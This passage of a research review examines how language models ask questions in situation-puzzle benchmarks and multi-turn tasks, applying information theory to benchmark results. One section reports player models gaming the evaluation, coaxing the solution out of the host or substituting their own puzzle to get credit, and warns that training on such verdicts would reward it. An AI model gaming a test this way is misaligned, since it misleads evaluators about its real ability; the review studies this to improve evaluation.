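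bits. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 1. At $p = 0.1$ it is only 0.47, because the player will usually hear the "no" it expected. So a question about one far-fetched explanation is worth about half as much as a question that splits the explanations evenly.

A host that can also reply "irrelevant" can give up to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits per reply. In the riverboat game, the host replied "irrelevant" to both "What happened?" and a question about life jackets from Baichuan-chat-13B. The reply about life jackets was informative, because they might have mattered. The host had to reply "irrelevant" to "What happened?" whatever the truth was, so that reply had a probability of 1 and carried $-\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

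An unreliable host also reduces the information gained from a question. If 7.5 percent of replies are wrong, about the rate human annotators found for GPT-4 when it acted as host for Llama2-chat-70B, even a yes/no question with equally likely answers gives only $1 - H(0.075)$, or 0.62 bits.

### When another question is worth its cost

More information doesn't always justify another question. Suppose the player considers three explanations for the capsized boat: the crowd moved (probability 0.5), the boat was overloaded (0.3), or the hull was cracked (0.2). If it answers now with the most likely explanation, it is right half the time. If it first asks "Did the passengers move?", a "yes" confirms that explanation, and a "no" raises the probability of overloading to 0.6. Asking first therefore gives it a $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$ chance of being right.

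The question raises that chance by 0.3, so it is worth asking if it costs less than 0.3 of the value of a right answer. In general, a player should ask another question when

$$\sum_a P(a)\max_S P(S \mid a) \;-\; \max_S P(S) \;>\; k$$

where $a$ runs over the possible replies and $k$ is the cost of the question. A player that is already 95 percent sure can gain 0.05 at most, so it should stop if $k$ is 0.1.

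A player who looks only one question ahead can stop asking far too early. With 1,000 equally likely explanations, one perfect yes/no question raises the chance of a right answer from 0.001 to 0.002, which seems too small a gain to justify asking it. But ten such questions can identify the right explanation, an average gain of about 0.1 per question. The better rule is to stop only when no series of further questions would improve the chance of a right answer enough to justify asking them.

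Most puzzle tests don't penalise questions until the player reaches a fixed limit. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as maximising the chance of a correct final answer while the player's actions together use no more than a budget $B$. Under this rule, a player that isn't sure of its answer has no reason to stop while it has rounds left. When an assistant questions a real user, the penalty per question, $k$, is above zero.

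### Early progress that flattens out

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, measured how much models learn as a game goes on. Their test, AR-Bench, has three tasks, each with 100 test puzzles and 25 rounds of questions:

- in detective cases, the player questions five suspects, some of whom mislead it, to find a murderer
- in situation puzzles, it asks a host yes/no questions
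- in number guessing, it looks for a four-digit code with no repeated digit, and learns after each guess how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place

The number game shows most clearly how far the models fell short, because the information needed to find the code is easy to calculate. There are 5,040 possible codes, so finding the right one takes $\log_2 5040$, or about 12.3 bits. Over 25 guesses, that is 0.49 bits per guess, barely more than a yes/no question provides when "yes" has a probability of 0.1. The feedback has 14 possible outcomes and can provide far more than that. GPT-4o still found only 35 percent of the codes. In the failed games, it misread the feedback 61 percent of the time.

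For the other two tasks, Zhou, Feng and colleagues wrote a list of key questions for each puzzle and had a judge model count how many the conversation had settled. Across models and tasks, progress scores rose by 7.7 points between rounds 5 and 10 but by only 2.5 points between rounds 20 and 25. After all 25 rounds, GPT-4o had settled 44.0 percent of the key questions in situation puzzles and 51.2 percent in detective cases.

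Some slowdown is natural because any player finds the obvious clues first. But extra rounds didn't help Llama 3.1 70B much. When it got 100 rounds, its progress score rose by 45.8 percent in the first 50 and by 6.7 percent in the last 50. It cracked 18 percent of the codes, up from 8 percent, but its final answers to the other two tasks hardly improved. Undergraduates who took the test did far better than GPT-4o, so the puzzles weren't impossibly hard.

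When Llama 3.1 8B got a situation puzzle wrong, its answer contained unsupported assumptions 90 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-4o. These newer models made the same mistake as Baichuan-chat-13B did with the cracked hull, even though they had more rounds in which to avoid it. However, AR-Bench requires an answer when the rounds run out, so a model that had learned too little by then had to guess.

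### Why training and search helped so little

Zhou, Feng and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama models. In one, a tree search, the model proposes several questions and a checker picks the most promising. This worked well only for number guessing, where a program can check a guess against the earlier feedback. For situation puzzles, the checker relied on rough signs of progress, such as whether the host had replied "yes". A "yes" is a poor sign of progress because a player who was already 90 percent sure of that answer gains only 0.15 bits of information from it. Llama 3.1 70B scored 52 percent with the search, lower than without it and about level with the 8-billion-parameter model's 53 percent.

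They also fine-tuned models on questions that had raised the progress score and tried direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. The fine-tuned model found none of the codes. DPO did worse than no training on both situation puzzles and number guessing.

These results leave open whether models can learn to ask better questions. All the training questions came from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak player, and the labels scored each question by its immediate effect, so a question that helped only by setting up the next one would have counted as a failure.

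### Eight hundred bowls of turtle soup

*What to Ask Next?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TurtleSoup-Bench, a set of 400 Chinese situation puzzles with English translations. Puzzle experts wrote 100 of them from scratch so that models couldn't have seen them in training. A player may ask up to 30 questions. DeepSeek R1 then judges the logic, details and overall conclusion of the player's final account, and these are combined into one score.

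Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 58.8 percent, and Qwen3-32B scored 48.1 percent. Four experienced human players, who played only the Chinese versions, scored about 13 points higher than Claude. The table gives the scores by puzzle type for one of the stronger models.

| Type of puzzle | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Chinese | Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | Humans, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime thriller | 52.4 | 33.6 | 69.9 |
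| Mind game | 47.9 | 30.7 | 73.1 |
| Supernatural | 57.4 | 35.0 | 75.1 |
| Constant change | 62.9 | 41.0 | 72.1 |
| Clever logic | 45.5 | 42.2 | 73.3 |
| Newly written | 51.7 | 34.2 | 67.9 |

Gemini scored low on "clever logic" puzzles in Chinese, but they were its best type in English. This contradicts Zhou, Wu and colleagues, who use the low Chinese score as evidence that models lack the imagination these puzzles need. They ran each puzzle only once, so some of the variation between types could be chance. The drop in scores from Chinese to English is less likely to be chance, and they attribute it to wordplay and cultural detail lost in translation.

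They describe four ways players fail. A player may fix on a word's most common meaning, fail to combine clues into one picture, miss an unusual motive or cause, or keep asking about an explanation that earlier replies have ruled out. In one puzzle, the narrator had promised to send rescuers to colleagues trapped in a desert, but his boss stopped him and they died. The player asked whether the promise was about keeping, using, returning or transferring an object, and was told "no" each time. Several turns later it was still asking whether the promise involved acquiring or creating an object.

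The host in that game also wrongly answered no when asked whether the broken promise had directly harmed the people the narrator owed, although they had died. In TurtleSoup-Bench the same model plays both roles, so a weak model asks worse questions and also gets worse replies, and its score can't separate the two effects.

The host also marks any reply that touches on a key clue, which makes the game easier than ordinary turtle soup. Without the marks, DeepSeek R1's score on the newly written puzzles fell from 57.1 to 46.7. The extra steps of summarising the evidence, guessing the genre and choosing among three draft questions added little without the marks, since a player with neither the marks nor these steps scored 46.2.

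### Puzzle results for newer models

In 2024, Chen and colleagues gave players up to 15 rounds per puzzle. The best player, GPT-4, solved 71.0 percent of the easy puzzles, 36.9 percent of the medium ones and 17.3 percent of the hard ones. It averaged 14.0 rounds on the hard puzzles, but that average mostly reflects how often it failed, because every unsolved puzzle counts as 15 rounds. On the hard puzzles it solved, it averaged about nine rounds.

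The 2026 test by Yue and colleagues is much harder. It has 46 puzzles and a limit of 20 rounds. None of the six models solved any puzzles without asking questions. With questions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 (30.4 percent), GPT-5 mini solved 8 (17.4 percent) and Qwen3-Max solved 2 (4.3 percent). With only 46 puzzles, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 45 percent.

A wrong guess in this test uses up one round, but the player may continue, so guessing early is much less harmful than in *LatEval*, where the first answer ends the game. The host can give a fourth reply, "both", to questions that mix true and false parts, such as "Did the captain panic and jump?" when he only panicked. The models still scored low under these more lenient rules, which suggests that they struggled to find good questions.

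Even so, none of the six is a flagship model of late 2026. Some of those flagships do well on puzzles that contain everything the solver needs. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) reports scores of 74.8 percent for GPT-6.1 and 66.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles from an online forum. These are different puzzles and don't require asking questions, so the scores don't show how well either model would question a host.

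### Right answers that solve nothing

Dong and colleagues inspected transcripts of games that allowed up to 50 rounds, with GPT-4o as the host. In these transcripts, players coaxed the answer out of the host or swapped in another puzzle.

In one puzzle, a grandmother forbids a child to eat apples of a certain colour. The player gave up and asked for the real reason. The host explained the whole plot, the player repeated it, and the host congratulated the player on guessing correctly. A player can also swap puzzles by proposing a new game, supplying its own puzzle and answering that, and it gets credit for solving the original.

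These shortcuts produced 71 percent of Llama3.1-8B's correct answers, mostly through swapped puzzles. The next table excludes them from the results of seven of the eleven models.

| Model | Judged correct, of 176 | Coaxed or swapped | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 | 6 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 39 | 9 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 21 | 15 | 6 |
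| QwQ-Plus | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 3 | 16 |

The ranking changes a good deal. Llama3.1-8B goes from narrowly beating QwQ-Plus to solving less than a third as many puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from seven puzzles to one. Even that lead is doubtful. Dong and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek was trained on some of the puzzles, since it guessed several key elements in very few rounds without asking about them, but they had no access to the training data to check.

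The coaxed answers are partly the host's failure, since its instructions told it not to reveal anything. Constrained decoding would prevent these leaks, because a host that can only output "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" can't explain the plot, whatever the player asks. Swapped puzzles need a different fix, such as giving the final answer to a separate judge that sees only the original puzzle and its solution.

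Some players gave up instead, with replies like "I cannot continue". Dong and colleagues don't count how often this happened. Saying "I don't know" after 50 useful questions is honest abstention, but saying it after five, with 45 more available at no penalty, is a failure to look for the information needed. As in *LatEval*, both get the same final-answer score.

Other players got stuck on one idea. One asked 14 questions in a row about who had taken a daughter away, going through her father, her mother, her sister and so on. If there were 16 equally likely culprits, naming them one at a time would take about 8.4 questions on average, while questions that each halve the list, such as "Is it a relative?", would take four. If nobody had taken her, first asking whether anyone had would have made all 14 questions unnecessary. A score based only on the final answer doesn't show these wasted questions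 when the player eventually names the right person.

### When a task arrives in pieces

Users often give an assistant part of a task at first and the rest later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models cope with this. They split 600 complete tasks into short pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the rate, the target and finally the melting in later messages. A model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting has to change its answer to five.

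All 15 models did worse when the task came in pieces over several messages, by an average of 39 percent. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped about as much as the others. Putting all the pieces into one message as a list preserved 95 percent of the original score, so the rewording caused little of the drop. Most of it came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on a task were only 16 percent worse than when it got the whole task at once, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

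Models did much worse when they gave a full answer early. On the coding and maths tasks, conversations where the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The figures include exceptions to Laban and colleagues' claim that waiting helped every model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 66.4 when it first answered in the fourth fifth and 50.2 in the last. The comparison doesn't prove that answering early caused the failures, since harder tasks may prompt both early answers and wrong ones.

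Their attempts to fix the problem provide better evidence. They tested two models on four of the tasks, either restating every piece in a final message or repeating all the earlier pieces at each turn.

| How the model got the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
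| One per turn, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

When the last message restated everything, GPT-4o had the same facts in that message as when it got them all at once. It still scored 14 points lower, so something earlier in the conversation lowered its score, probably its own previous answers. Correct programs written over several turns were 27 percent longer than those written in one turn, which fits the idea that models patch an old answer when they should start again.

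The simulated user delivered the next piece whether or not the model asked for it, and a wrong answer carried no penalty if a correct one followed. The test therefore measures whether a model can wait and revise more than whether it can ask. Given the result, users whose conversation has gone wrong will probably do better to put all the facts into a new chat than to correct the model again.

Newer models still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports losses for all five models it tested, and a high score on complete tasks didn't guarantee a small loss on tasks split across turns. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where models could search for documents, the best model, 5.6 Luna, lost an average of 5.4 points on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Its scores fell significantly in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and question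 set. This loss is large enough to matter, but it can't be compared with the 39 percent because the scoring is different.

### Questions that keep their form and lose their point

A model can also keep asking questions for too long without learning anything. In *Format Inertia*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied models that interview patients before a doctor's appointment. These models must follow strict format rules, including rules on the language of the reply, banned words and the number of answer options. Each question should also bring out new information that helps with a diagnosis.

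They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 interviews that doctors conducted with a simulated patient. Most of these were short, as in real practice. They then built a second training set of the same size, with equal numbers of interviews from each range of lengths. They tested every version of the model on 100 new patient profiles.

| Gemma 3 4B | Replies that follow every format rule | Useful questions |
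|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.1% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 interviews, mostly short | 96.0% | 82.4% |
| 8,000 interviews, mostly short | 96.6% | 81.1% |
| 1,000 interviews, balanced lengths | 96.7% | 89.1% |

Training on mostly short interviews corrected the format but made the questions less useful, and using eight times as much of the same data made them slightly worse. Late in an interview, the model reused its earlier wording and sometimes repeated a question exactly. A truthful patient will give the same reply to the same question, so by the measure above, the repeat provides zero bits of information even if it follows the format perfectly. Lim and colleagues call this format inertia.

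The average effect is modest: in a 20-question interview, the number of useless questions would rise from about 2.6 to 3.5. But the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 3B and in Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and failures were most common at the interview lengths that were rarest in the training data. Two medical experts checked 240 of the judge model's ratings and largely agreed with them.

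Balancing the lengths improved the results in both columns, so training can improve format and questions at the same time. The reason it worked is less clear, but Lim and colleagues point out that longer interviews tend to involve more complicated patients, and the balanced set may have helped by including more of those cases. A developer who tracked only the format score would have seen 96.0, 96.6 and 96.7 percent and concluded that the three training sets were equally good.

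### Rewarding the whole conversation

The fine-tuning in these experiments judged or imitated one turn at a time. The alternative is to let the model finish the conversation and reward it for the result. If it asks $n$ questions, the reward could be

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{final answer correct}] - kn$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is again the cost of a question. This puts the stopping rule into the training. With $k = 0$, nothing discourages the model from using every round. With a large $k$, it learns to answer at once.

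*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to whole conversations of the kind Laban and colleagues used. The model keeps a running memory of what it has learned. It trains only on maths problems from one dataset, GSM8K, split into pieces, but according to the paper, the gains carry over to other kinds of problem, including some with long texts. The facts arrive without the model asking for them, so this training can teach it to wait and to combine facts, but not to choose a question. The paper also cites work by Li and colleagues (2026) on training models to detect whether the pieces so far are enough to solve a problem, which is close to a learned stopping rule.

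*Found in Conversation* (2026) trains five smaller models on similar data, then compares each model's score on split tasks with the original model's score when all the pieces come in one message. This is a sensible way to judge such repairs, because otherwise a general improvement in maths could look like a better grasp of conversation.

Rewarding only the result makes it hard to tell which turns helped. Suppose the software samples eight games of one puzzle, the player wins three, and training subtracts the average reward, 0.375, from each game's reward (taking $k = 0$). Every question in a winning game then gets a score of +0.625, even a pointless "What happened?", and every question in a losing game gets −0.375, even a clever one. These errors should average out, but only over many games. As with format rules, training also needs some successes to reward, and a player that wins 4.3 percent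 of the time, like Qwen3-Max, would lose all eight games about 70 percent of the time.

Rewarding each question for the uncertainty it removes would give faster feedback. If $H_t$ is the player's remaining uncertainty in bits after turn $t$, the rewards over a game of $T$ turns add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (H_{t-1} - H_t) = H_0 - H_T$$

so a player can't earn more by repeating a question or by splitting one into several. This works for a four-digit code, where a program can list every remaining possibility. Nobody can list every story that would explain a capsized boat, so for situation puzzles a model would have to estimate the uncertainty, and the training would inherit its mistakes.

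The final verdict also has to be sound. If developers had trained Llama3.1-8B on the host's verdicts in Dong and colleagues' games, they would have rewarded it mostly for coaxing or swapping, and it would have learned to do more of both.
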